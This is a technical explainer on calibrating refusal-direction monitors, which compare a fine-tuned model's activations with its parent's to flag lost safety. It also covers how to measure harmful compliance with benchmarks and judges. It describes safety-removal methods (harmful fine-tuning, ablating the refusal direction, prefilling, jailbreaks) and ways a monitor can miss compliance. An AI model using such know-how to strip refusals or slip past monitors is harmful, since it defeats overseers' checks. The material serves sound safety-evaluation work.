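# Calibrating refusal-direction monitors of fine-tuned language models against measured harmful compliance

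## What the monitor reads and what it is meant to predict

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit it to one job, such as answering a shop's customers or summarising medical notes. The existing model is normally a chat model that its developer has trained to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for a phishing email or for instructions for breaking into a building. After fine-tuning, it may refuse fewer of them. A company that sells fine-tuning has both the original (the parent model) and the customer's fine-tuned copy, and wants to know whether the copy complies with requests that the parent refuses.

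A refusal-direction monitor takes little compute to check whether fine-tuning has made a language model more likely to comply with harmful requests. It gives the same harmful requests to the fine-tuned model and its parent, takes one number from each model's internal activity before either starts to reply, and raises an alarm if the fine-tuned model's number is too far below the parent's. This number doesn't measure compliance directly, so someone has to establish how well it tracks compliance.

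In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, for less than $0.20, and got a model that would follow nearly any harmful instruction. Ten examples with no explicitly toxic content, which they wrote to make the model put obedience first, had much the same effect, so filtering the training data is not enough to prevent this. Ordinary datasets such as Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, also weakened refusals, but less. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites similar observations for several Llama and Mistral models trained on Alpaca.

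Providers already have more direct checks. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists filters on the training data, evaluations of the finished model, and moderation during use. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a service that screens the customer's data before training and simulates conversations with the model afterwards. If the model produces harmful content above a fixed rate, the customer cannot deploy it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* states in general terms that the company checks all fine-tuned models. OpenAI is winding down its self-serve fine-tuning, and its *Deprecations* page gives January 6, 2027 as the date when existing customers can no longer start new jobs. The models they have already fine-tuned will stay available until OpenAI retires the base models.

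Simulating a conversation with a model takes much more work than reading its activations. Generating a reply takes one pass through the network for each token (a word or a piece of a word), and then a human or a model judges whether the reply is harmful. The monitor needs one pass per request and no judge. A provider could run it on every customer's model, or on every training checkpoint, and run the full test only on the models it flags.

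### Activations, templates and adapters

A transformer, the type of network behind most chat models, processes text through a stack of layers. Llama-2 7B, a small Meta model often used in this literature, has 32. For each token, the network keeps a vector of up to several thousand numbers, and each layer adds its output to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is an activation. An activation can depend only on its own token and earlier ones, so only activations at or after the end of the user's message can depend on all of it.

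Software wraps each request to a chat model in a chat template, a fixed set of marker tokens around the user's words. The tokens after the request, called post-instruction tokens, close the user's turn and open the model's. They are the same for every prompt and sit just before the reply, which makes them a natural place to take a reading. They also affect refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that leaving them out reduced Llama-3 8B's refusals of harmful instructions from 96.0% to 58.9%.

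Customers' copies come from either full fine-tuning, which retrains all the model's weights, or low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices in each layer. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the second method, which cut the number of trainable parameters for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000. Neither method changes the number of entries in the activation vector, so a provider can measure the parent model and the copy along the same direction.

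### The refusal direction and the projection

The direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran a chat model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, and averaged the activations within each group. Write $\mathbf{x}(t)$ for the activation on prompt $t$ at some fixed layer and post-instruction token. The two averages and the refusal direction are then

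$$\boldsymbol{\mu} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} \mathbf{x}(t), \qquad \boldsymbol{\nu} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} \mathbf{x}(t),$$

$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu} - \boldsymbol{\nu}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{r}} = \frac{\mathbf{r}}{\lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert}.$$

This subtraction is called difference in means. Dividing $\mathbf{r}$ by its length, which is the distance between the two averages, gives the unit vector $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, which has the same direction. The projection of any activation is its dot product with this unit vector, $p(t) = \hat{\mathbf{r}} \cdot \mathbf{x}(t)$, a single number per prompt.

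A three-dimensional example shows how it behaves. Suppose the parent's average activation is (3, 2, 4) on harmful prompts and (1, 1, 2) on harmless ones. Then $\mathbf{r}$ = (2, 1, 2), its length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). The last three rows below show the results for one new harmful request in the parent and in two imaginary fine-tuned copies.

| Activation | Vector | Projection |
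|---|---|---|
| Parent, average over harmful prompts | (3, 2, 4) | 5.33 |
| Parent, average over harmless prompts | (1, 1, 2) | 2.33 |
| Parent, new harmful request | (4, 1, 3) | 5 |
| Copy A, same request | (2, 3, 1) | 3 |
| Copy B, same request | (5, 3, 1) | 5 |

In the parent, the request falls close to the harmful average. In copy A, it falls much closer to the harmless average. The projection shift, which is the copy's projection minus the parent's, is −2, and a monitor would treat that as a warning. Copy B has a projection shift of zero, although its activation moved by (1, 2, −2), a distance of 3, which is nearly as far as copy A's 3.5. The shift is zero because all of copy B's movement is at right angles to the refusal direction.

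### What removing and adding the direction did

Arditi and colleagues did more than compute the direction. They tested it on 13 open chat models from five families, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, with two interventions. To remove the direction they subtracted each activation's component along it,

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}} \cdot \mathbf{x}),$$

at every layer and every token, which makes the projection zero throughout the network. They then put 100 harmful instructions from the JailbreakBench benchmark to the models. Unaltered, the models refused nearly all of them; without the direction they largely lost the ability to refuse and gave unsafe replies. To add the direction they put $\mathbf{r}$ into the activations at one layer while the models read 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, and the models began to refuse those. Gemma 7B, which had happily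 listed the health benefits of yoga, now declined on the ground that yoga can be dangerous.

These are strong causal results, but both interventions change the activations along the direction, whereas a monitor only measures them. The paper's closest experiment to monitoring was smaller. It used one model, Qwen 1.8B, and one adversarial suffix, a string of odd-looking text that makes the model comply when an attacker appends it to a harmful request. Over 128 harmful instructions, the alignment of the last token's activation with the refusal direction was high. It stayed high with a random suffix of the same length, but fell to about the level of harmless instructions with the adversarial suffix. A low reading therefore accompanied compliance in this experiment. However, the drop came from changing the prompt, not the weights, and one suffix on one small model is weak evidence for a claim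 about fine-tuning.

### Why a causal result about refusal is not a measure of compliance

Removing the refusal direction shows how a model behaves when the projection is zero at every layer. Fine-tuning might instead lower the projection by a fifth at the monitored layer and leave the other layers unchanged. The removal experiment does not show how harmful compliance varies between the unmodified model and full removal.

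Even when the component along the refusal direction is zero, compliance rates vary widely. Arditi and colleagues also edited the weights of six models so that no layer could write along the direction, which kept the component at zero in every test. They gave these models 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The attack success rate, which is the share of replies that a judge model counted as successful, ranged from 4.4% for Llama-2 70B to 84.3% for Qwen 14B. Much of that spread depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. When the default system prompt was removed, the rate for the edited Llama-2 70B rose from 4.4% to 62.9%. Comparing only copies of a single parent model avoids the differences between model families, but not the effect of a customer's system prompt.

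A model can also fail to refuse without producing harmful content. Arditi and colleagues scored refusal and harmfulness separately because the two scores can disagree. They detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and used a classifier to detect harmful content. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one altered model did not refuse, but its recipe of baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt would not make an explosive.

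The difference-in-means method contrasts harmful prompts with harmless ones. A well-behaved parent model refuses the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones, so the averages alone cannot show whether the direction represents "this is harmful" or "I will refuse". Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this and use "refusal direction" only as a description of function. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* presents evidence that models encode the two at different token positions and that they do not always occur together. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found the two directions close to perpendicular in OpenAI's open reasoning model GPT-OSS, with a cosine of 0.16 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). If a monitor's direction mostly represents harmfulness, a fine-tuned copy could still register that a request is harmful, keep a normal projection,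 and comply anyway.

Fine-tuning studies disagree about how much of the loss of safety the refusal direction explains. *RefusalGuard* (2026) takes a systematic fall in the projection after fine-tuning to mean that harmful prompts activate the safety-relevant structure less strongly. The monitor rests on the same assumption, but applies it to a single direction rather than a set of them. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) identifies drift in the direction as one of the main causes of lost safety, and reports that holding the direction in place during training reduced the loss. However, *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared several ways of mixing replayed examples into successive rounds of training, and found that how well a method preserved the parent model's direction did not predict which method left the lowest harmful compliance. Two of the resulting Llama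 models also differed widely in how much they still relied on their own refusal direction, since removing it eliminated 71% of refusals in one and 6% in the other.

These findings are compatible. Keeping the refusal direction fixed may be a good way to keep a model safe, but not the only way. If so, a monitor will sometimes flag a fine-tuned model that still refuses, but through a different mechanism. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) adds that fine-tuning can change the layer and token at which the direction is found, so a monitor that reads the parent model's layer and token may miss a mechanism that still works elsewhere.

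### Two meanings of calibration

The link between projection and compliance therefore has to be measured, which is the purpose of calibration. Calibration can mean two different tasks. The monitor's score here is the average drop in projection over a set of harmful prompts, so a higher score is more worrying.

One use of the score is to predict a model's harmful compliance rate. A provider collects many fine-tuned copies of a parent model, measures each copy's score and harmful compliance rate, and fits a curve to the results. The curve might predict that a copy with a score of 2 will comply with about 30% of harmful requests. It is well calibrated if copies with that score do comply with about 30% on average.

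The other job is to set an alarm threshold with known error rates. This requires only defining an unsafe copy (for example, one with a harmful compliance rate above 5%) and counting how often the alarm is wrong about safe copies and about unsafe ones, and it does not require a curve.

A monitor can do one of these jobs well and the other badly. If every unsafe copy scores above 1.5 and every safe copy scores below it, the threshold separates them perfectly, even if the scores don't help predict whether an unsafe copy complies with 10% of requests or 90%. Conversely, if half the copies that score 2 comply with 60% of requests and the other half with none, a curve that predicts 30% at that score matches their average, but an alarm there is wrong half the time.

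The false-alarm rate is the share of safe copies that the monitor flags, and the miss rate is the share of unsafe copies that it does not flag. Suppose a provider tests 200 copies, of which 180 are safe and 20 unsafe, and the monitor flags 9 of the safe ones and 16 of the unsafe ones. The false-alarm rate is 9/180, or 5%, and the miss rate is 4/20, or 20%. The share of alarms that are false is a different figure, here 9/25, or 36%, and it changes with how common unsafe copies are. A provider can estimate the false-alarm rate from safe copies alone but needs unsafe copies to estimate the miss rate. Those unsafe copies should resemble the ones customers will produce, which is much harder to arrange.

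AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a monitor's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe copy scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. If unsafe copies score 5, 4 and 1 and safe copies score 3, 2, 1.5 and 0.5, the unsafe copy scores higher in nine of the twelve pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUROC shows that a good threshold may exist, but not where it lies or what the miss rate will be at the low false-alarm rate a business can tolerate. The pairs here are of models because the monitor is meant to separate unsafe models from safe ones. A direction can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly within one model and still be poor at separating unsafe models from safe ones.

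The projection should also be compared with an even simpler measure, the log-odds that the reply will open with a token typical of refusals, such as the "I" of "I cannot". Arditi and colleagues used this measure as a quick estimate of refusal. The forward pass that produces the projection can also produce these log-odds with almost no extra computation, so a provider has reason to prefer the projection only if it predicts measured compliance better.

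### From direction to alarm

In order, the monitor works like this:

1. Run the parent on the extraction set, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, and compute the difference in means at each candidate layer and post-instruction token.
2. Fix one layer and one token position. Arditi and colleagues chose by the effect that removing or adding each candidate had on refusal.
3. Run the parent on the reading set, a separate collection of prompts, and store its projections.
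4. Run the fine-tuned copy on the same prompts with the same template, and project its activations at the same place onto the same direction.
5. Subtract the parent's projections from the copy's, prompt by prompt, and reduce the shifts to one score. The simplest score is the average drop on harmful prompts; another is the change in the harmful-harmless gap, the distance between a model's mean projections on the two kinds of prompt.
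6. Compare the score with a threshold that the provider has set beforehand, using copies whose harmful compliance rate it has measured.
7. If the score exceeds the threshold, raise the alarm and send the copy for a full behavioural test, or block it.

The provider carries out steps 1 to 3 once for each parent and repeats only the remaining steps for each customer. Setting the threshold in step 6 takes the most work, because every copy used to set it needs the same generated and judged replies that the monitor is supposed to make unnecessary.

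## Measuring harmful compliance

To measure a model's harmful compliance rate, a provider chooses a set of harmful requests, sends them to the model in a fixed way, decides what counts as compliance, and has a judge apply that rule to every reply. Each of these choices can change the result by ten percentage points or more. The provider should therefore keep them the same for the parent and every copy, and find out how often the judge is wrong.

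### Three things a test can count

A test can count replies that do not refuse, replies in which the model tries to comply, or replies that contain usable harmful content, and these counts can differ. A model that changes the subject has not refused, but it has not tried to comply either. When the altered model tested by Arditi and colleagues gave a harmless bomb recipe, it tried to comply but produced nothing usable.

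A model's non-refusal rate can be several times its compliance rate. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 7B, a small open chat model, on 900 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests so that a model will answer them. Judge models sorted the replies into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The study's reference judge labelled 52.0% of the replies as something other than a refusal, but 16.9% as compliance. Nearly all the other non-refusals were evasions, such as a general overview or a story with no harmful detail.

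People who label replies usually check whether the model tried to comply, not whether the content would work. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, used a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance without reservations) and counted scores of 3 (partial compliance) and above as harmful. They counted malicious code that would not run if the model had evidently tried to write it. A compliant reply is not necessarily useful. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, tested what models know about real crimes and found that this knowledge did not match the models' jailbreak success rates.

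The most suitable target for calibrating a refusal monitor is whether the model attempts the request and provides at least some of the requested content. Whether that content works depends on what the model knows about subjects such as chemistry or locks, and there is no obvious reason why a projection onto the refusal direction would track this knowledge. A provider that wants to estimate real-world danger needs a different test.

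Keyword matching, which Arditi and colleagues used to detect refusals, is a cruder test of compliance than any of these. It counts every reply without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, so it misclassifies refusals in unusual words, as well as replies that apologise before giving full instructions. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested a similar detector on replies from five OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models. The detector labelled fewer than 1% of the replies unsafe, and missed most of the unsafe replies and most of the softly worded refusals. Fine-tuning makes the problem worse, because a customer's data can teach a model to phrase its refusals differently without making it refuse any less.

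### When a fine-tuned model stops making sense

Some fine-tuned models answer harmful requests with nonsense. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets and then gave them 1,840 harmful prompts. Two of the datasets, ARC and BoolQ, teach a model to reply with a single letter or with true or false. Some of the models trained on them replied to harmful requests in the same way.

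Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, labelled many useless replies unsafe, such as "C" in response to a request for a phishing email. For the Qwen 8B checkpoint that scored highest on ARC, its labels gave a harmful rate of 35.8%, against 6.8% before fine-tuning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the replies behind large swings like this one and found incoherent text and unreliable judgments. They concluded that Llama Guard was mistaking a lack of capability for a lack of safety.

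Counting "C" as a refusal would also be a mistake, because a model that has learned to answer everything with a letter might pick the correct one when a harmful question is multiple-choice. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore suggest rewriting the test in the format of the customer's task. They also recommend checking the replies for high perplexity, a sign of incoherence. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is according to another language model.

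The simplest remedy is to label incoherent replies separately. Under the rubric in *Token Buncher* (2025), a reply must be coherent to count as a violation, and *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) has an "invalid" category. The number of replies labeled invalid still depends on the judge. Among one model's replies in Swahili, GPT-4o labeled 94 invalid and Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled 71. The provider must also choose the denominator. If a copy gives harmful content in 24 of 240 replies and nonsense in 96, its harmful compliance rate is 10% of all replies but 17% of the coherent ones. Reporting the share of incoherent replies next to the rate lets readers calculate both.

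### The benchmarks

Much of this literature takes its requests or its judges from four public benchmarks. HarmBench, which Schwinn and colleagues used for their requests, has 400 requests in its test set, sorted by subject and type. Some come with a passage of text that the request refers to. The benchmark's judge is a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B that gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether a reply carries out the request. HarmBench also includes 596 replies, each labeled by three people, which are useful for testing other judges.

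Arditi and colleagues ran models with the refusal direction removed on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench. The benchmark scores each reply as jailbroken or not, and includes 300 examples for comparing judges. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) used those examples in *Know Thy Judge*. Some are new, and the rest come from HarmBench and an older collection called AdvBench. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) found that models answered some of JailbreakBench's requests without any attack, possibly because newer safety policies no longer forbid them. If a model already answers a request before fine-tuning, that request can't be used to test whether fine-tuning removed a refusal.

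StrongREJECT, unlike the other three, grades how much a reply helps. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reproduces the prompt for StrongREJECT's judge, a fine-tuned Gemma 2B. The judge gives 1 to a reply that refuses or offers nothing useful, and 5 to one that meets the request with specific, detailed and correct information. A disclaimer does not count as a refusal if useful information comes with it. Calculating an attack success rate from these grades requires a cut-off. Schwinn and colleagues used the judge's scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.5 as harmful. Ten replies that each score 0.4 would then have an attack success rate of zero but an average score of 0.4.

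SORRY-Bench has 440 unsafe requests across 44 risk categories. Its judge, a Mistral 7B model fine-tuned on 2,640 hand-labelled pairs of requests and replies, classifies each reply as fulfilling or refusing the request.

The choice of benchmark can determine whether a fine-tuned copy appears more or less harmful than its parent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama 8B on grade-school maths problems and scored it with Llama Guard throughout. By the end of training, its harmful rate was well below the parent's on SORRY-Bench but above the parent's on 500 unambiguously harmful requests that they had picked from the BeaverTails collection. The choice of judge can also reverse the result. As they trained Llama 1B on Alpaca for five epochs (passes through the data), the harmful rate measured by Llama Guard often fell while the compliance rate measured by the SORRY-Bench judge rose. Llama Guard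 assesses whether a reply is unsafe, while the SORRY-Bench judge assesses whether it does what the user wanted, so a harmless answer to a harmful request can count as both safe and compliant.

### Direct requests, jailbreaks and prefilled replies

A tester can put a harmful request to a model directly, disguise it with a jailbreak, or prefill the reply. Prefilling means writing the first few tokens of the model's answer, such as "Sure, here is", and letting the model continue. Compliance rates differ so much between these methods that they are best treated as separate calibration targets.

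Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured all three on the same small chat models to find out whether quantization affects refusal. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer digits so that the model fits on a phone or laptop. The rates below are for the original, unquantized models. The direct and prefilled columns use the same 562 harmful requests, while the jailbreak column uses 200 prompts from a different collection, some of them mild.

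| Model | Direct | Two tokens prefilled | Eight tokens prefilled | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.6% | 10.9% | 18.0% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.4% | 29.0% | 30.6% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.4% | 3.2% | 10.5% | 23.5% |

Changing a model's weights can also change one of these rates without changing another. When Kaya rounded the weights to 4 bits, Qwen2.5 3B's harmful rate with eight prefilled tokens rose by 6.2 points, but its compliance with a further 400 jailbreak prompts did not change significantly. Llama 3.2 3B's prefilled rate stayed the same, while its compliance with the jailbreak prompts fell by 10.3 points. A provider that calibrates a monitor against one kind of test therefore cannot assume that the calibration holds for another.

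Direct requests fit the monitor best, because the monitor takes its reading after the request and before the reply. Prefilled text comes after that point, so the reading cannot depend on it. However, compliance rates on direct requests are low. Qwen2.5 3B complied in nine of 562 replies (1.6%), which leaves little variation to calibrate against unless the provider also has copies that comply much more often.

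Many jailbreak tests count an attack on a request as successful if any one of several attempts works, so the judge's false positives accumulate. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, 50 harmless replies to one request will produce at least one false success 64% of the time. Schwinn and colleagues examined best-of-N, an attack that tries many slightly altered versions of a prompt. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before they corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards. Whichever target the provider chooses, it should test the parent and the copy with the same number of attempts, the same limit on reply length and the same system prompt, which can itself change the attack success rate.

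### How often judges and people disagree

Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that most jailbreak studies check their own judge on their own data, so their published agreement figures are hard to compare. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) ran four judges on the same 596 human-labelled replies from HarmBench. Precision is the share of the replies a judge flags that people also call harmful. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags. The last column is calculated from Gao's figures.

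| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | Replies flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

People called about 45% of these replies harmful. The last three judges are general chat models with a short grading prompt that Gao did not tune, so a better prompt might have raised their sensitivity. When Gao put a single sentence of refusal before replies that these judges had correctly flagged, they changed their verdict on 39% to 88% of them, while the HarmBench classifier changed its verdict on 0.4%. If fine-tuning changes how often a model apologises before it complies, a judge with this weakness will report a change in compliance that did not happen.

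A judge can agree fairly well with a reference judge overall and still be useless for estimating a compliance rate. Bin Safi gave the same 900 replies from Qwen2.5 7B to eight judges, which labelled between 1.0% and 24.8% of them compliant. When Llama 3.1 8B judged 900 replies from another model, it labelled none compliant, yet its labels matched the reference judge's 78.0% of the time because most of the replies were refusals and it labelled those correctly. The small judges mostly mislabelled compliant replies as evasion, especially when a reply presented harmful instructions as fiction or history. Reporting how many replies a judge puts in each category is easy and reveals this failure. The reference judge also undercounted compliance, labelling 16.5% of replies compliant where people labelled 27.1%, on a sample of the Qwen replies weighted to represent all 900.

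A small model can still be a good judge. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested judges on a simpler question, whether the reply gives meaningful help with the harmful request, and compared their answers with the consensus of two human raters. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.90 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.94 for Mistral 7B. In Bin Safi's four-way test, a Mistral 7B model recognised 2 of the 152 replies that the reference judge had labelled as compliance. The two tests used different replies as well as different questions, so the comparison does not show which caused the difference in results.

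Schwinn and colleagues report the most pessimistic figures. They collected 6,642 human labels and found that several widely used judges performed close to chance. On replies to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B. However, the researchers labelled only replies that the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged, and then balanced the harmful and harmless ones. This removed nearly all the plain refusals, which judges get right. The result therefore applies to doubtful replies rather than to a whole test, but those replies strongly affect the measured compliance rate when true compliance is rare.

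Fewer studies have checked judges on fine-tuned models, and their results are mixed. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation*, people rated 136 of 300 replies from three fine-tuned models unsafe and GPT-4o rated 150 unsafe, although errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out in these totals. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports a harder check, in which the researchers agreed with the judge on 91% of 80 replies to prompts where it had rated two fine-tuned models differently. In *Beyond Creed* (2026), a study of low-rank adaptation, agreement between two judges varied by model family, with a kappa of 0.81 for Llama, 0.72 for Gemma and 0.58 for Qwen. Bin Safi also summarises a 2026 workshop paper by Tamsal and Rusert, which found that the choice of evaluator can inflate the measured change in a fine-tuned model's safety about threefold.

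### What Kaya's human labels showed

Kaya, who also recorded refusal-direction projections for the same models, shows how a judge's errors affect a comparison between two versions of a model. The design would work equally well for a parent model and a fine-tuned copy. Both versions received the same 562 requests, with each reply prefilled with the same eight tokens of a compliant reply. A judge model, Qwen2.5 14B, labelled each reply as complying, partly complying, not complying or incoherent, and Kaya counted the first two labels as harmful. Kaya then compared the versions prompt by prompt.

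For the human check, Kaya labelled 800 replies in 400 pairs. These included all 250 pairs in which the judge had labelled one version's reply harmful and the other's harmless. The other 150 were sampled at random from pairs with matching labels. For each model, 25 came from the pairs the judge had labelled harmful on both sides and 25 from those it had labelled harmless on both. Kaya saw the two replies in random order, without knowing which version had written them or how the judge had labelled them. Weighting made the sample represent all the requests. For Qwen2.5 3B, for example, Kaya labelled 25 of the 393 pairs in which the judge had found neither reply harmful, so each represents about 16 requests. Sampling the matching pairs reduces the labelling work, but if Kaya disagrees with the judge on even a few pairs in such a group, the estimate can change substantially.

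The judge and the human labels agreed on 78%, 81% and 90% of replies for the three models. Most of the disagreements went in one direction. When the judge called a Qwen2.5 3B reply harmful, Kaya usually agreed, but the judge missed many replies that Kaya counted as harmful. Across both versions of that model, the judge labelled 21.1% of replies harmful and Kaya labelled 38.3% harmful. Quantization increased the harmful share by an estimated 6.2 points according to the judge and 19.4 points according to Kaya's labels (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4). Kaya was the only annotator, so how far another person would have agreed is unknown.

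Much of the gap is related to reply length. Kaya stopped every reply at 128 tokens, and 85% of the replies from the quantized Qwen2.5 3B reached the limit. Many began with something like a refusal and were cut off at about the point where they started to comply. Kaya counted a reply as harmful once it had clearly begun to deliver the content, whereas the judge tended to require the content itself. They disagreed on 27.9% of the truncated replies and 12.9% of the complete ones. A provider can avoid most of this by allowing longer replies. If cost rules that out, the rubric should at least specify how to label a truncated reply.

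Kaya also measured how often the judge's labels change without any meaningful change to the model. Rounding the weights to 8 bits barely affects a model's predictions, but it changed the wording of most replies and the judge's label on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of requests for the three models. The overall harmful rates moved by no more than 1.2 percentage points because label changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out. When Kaya sampled each token at random instead of always taking the most probable one, two runs of the same original Llama model received different labels on 18.9% of requests.

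Judges also add some instability. Bin Safi's reference judge labelled every reply three times and gave inconsistent labels to 12.1% of them, while the compliance rate it measured stayed between 16.6% and 17.0%. A provider should therefore not treat a single request that the parent refused and the copy answered as evidence of lost safety. The compliance rate is better to calibrate against because it is far more stable than the individual labels.

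### Correcting the rate for the judge's errors

If the provider knows how often the judge errs, it can estimate the true rate from the observed one. Let $\theta$ be the true harmful compliance rate, $s$ the judge's sensitivity and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share of harmless replies that it flags. The judge flags a share $s$ of the harmful replies and a share $f$ of the others, so the observed rate $q$ is

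$$q = s\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \theta = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 2%, and it flags 20% of replies. The corrected rate of harmful replies is (20 − 2)/(60 − 2) = 18/58, or about 31%. As a check, in 100 replies the judge would correctly flag about 18.6 of the 31 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 1.4 of the other 69, for a total of about 20.

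Gao and Schwinn and colleagues use a simpler correction, multiplying the observed rate by the judge's precision. This corrects for false positives but not for missed harm. It works well for the HarmBench classifier in Gao's data, where it lowers the rate from 53% to 44%, close to the human figure of 45%, but for Qwen2.5 7B it leaves the rate at about 8%. Unlike sensitivity and the false-positive rate, precision also depends on how common harmful replies are, so a value the provider measured on one copy may be wrong for a copy that complies more often.

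The fuller correction needs good estimates of both error rates. In the example above, the corrected rate would be 37.5% if the sensitivity were 50%, and 26.5% if it were 70%. When the observed rate is below the judge's false-positive rate, the formula returns a negative number, and the provider can conclude only that the true rate is probably low.

A more serious problem is that the judge may make different errors on the parent and on the copy. If its error rates are the same for both, it only shrinks the difference between them. With the error rates above, a true rise from 10% to 20% appears as a rise from 7.8% to 13.6%. But if true compliance stays at 10% and fine-tuning makes the copy's replies so odd that the judge's false-positive rate on them is 15%, the observed rate goes from 7.8% to 19.5%. If the provider corrects that figure with the error rates it measured on the parent, it gets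 about 30%, three times the true rate. Llama Guard made this kind of error on the single-letter replies.

The human-labelled sample should therefore include replies from the parent and from copies fine-tuned on several kinds of customer data. It should also include replies that the judge labelled harmless, since the judge's sensitivity cannot be estimated without them.

### Sampling error

Even if the judge makes no errors, the measured compliance rate has sampling error because the test uses a limited number of requests. For a rate $p$ on $n$ independent requests, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and the 95% margin is about 1.96 times that. If a copy complies with 14 of 240 requests, its rate is 5.8%, with a standard error of 1.5 points and a margin of about 3 points. The interval runs from roughly 3% to 9%, so if the provider defines an unsafe copy as one with a rate above 5%, this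 test cannot determine whether the copy is unsafe. Reducing the margin to one point at this rate would take about 2,100 requests. A copy that complies with none of the 240 could still have a true rate of a little over 1%.

Correcting for the judge's errors widens the margin further. If the judge has a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 2%, an observed 5.8% becomes 6.6%, and the 3-point margin, divided by 0.58, becomes about 5 points, before allowing for uncertainty in the error rates. This noise also limits how well a monitor can appear to perform, because even a score that tracked true compliance exactly would only roughly match the measured rates.

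Giving the parent and the copy the same requests helps to estimate a change in compliance more precisely. In Kaya's comparison of the two Qwen2.5 3B versions, the judge's labels differed on 101 of the 562 requests. The judge labelled only the quantized version's reply harmful on 68 of these, and only the original's on 33. The difference is 35/562, or 6.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Two separate sets of 562 requests with the same rates would have given a margin of about 4.8 points. Both margins assume that the requests are independent. Rewordings of one question are not, so Kaya grouped the SORRY-Bench results by their 120 underlying questions when computing the intervals.

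## Choosing the prompts for the readings

Calibration uses an extraction set of prompts to find the refusal direction, a reading set to compute the projections, and an evaluation set, usually one of the benchmarks in the previous section, to measure the harmful compliance rate. Good harmful requests are scarce, but using the same ones in all three sets makes the monitor look more accurate than it is.

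### Keeping the three sets apart

Arditi and colleagues took their harmful extraction prompts from AdvBench and two similar collections, and used 32 requests from HarmBench's validation set to help choose among the candidate directions. They removed any instructions that the extraction and validation sets shared with each other or with the test benchmarks. This step is necessary even when the sets come from different benchmarks. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) pooled 1,973 prompts from five benchmarks and dropped 27 as duplicates. A search for identical text would miss reworded duplicates.

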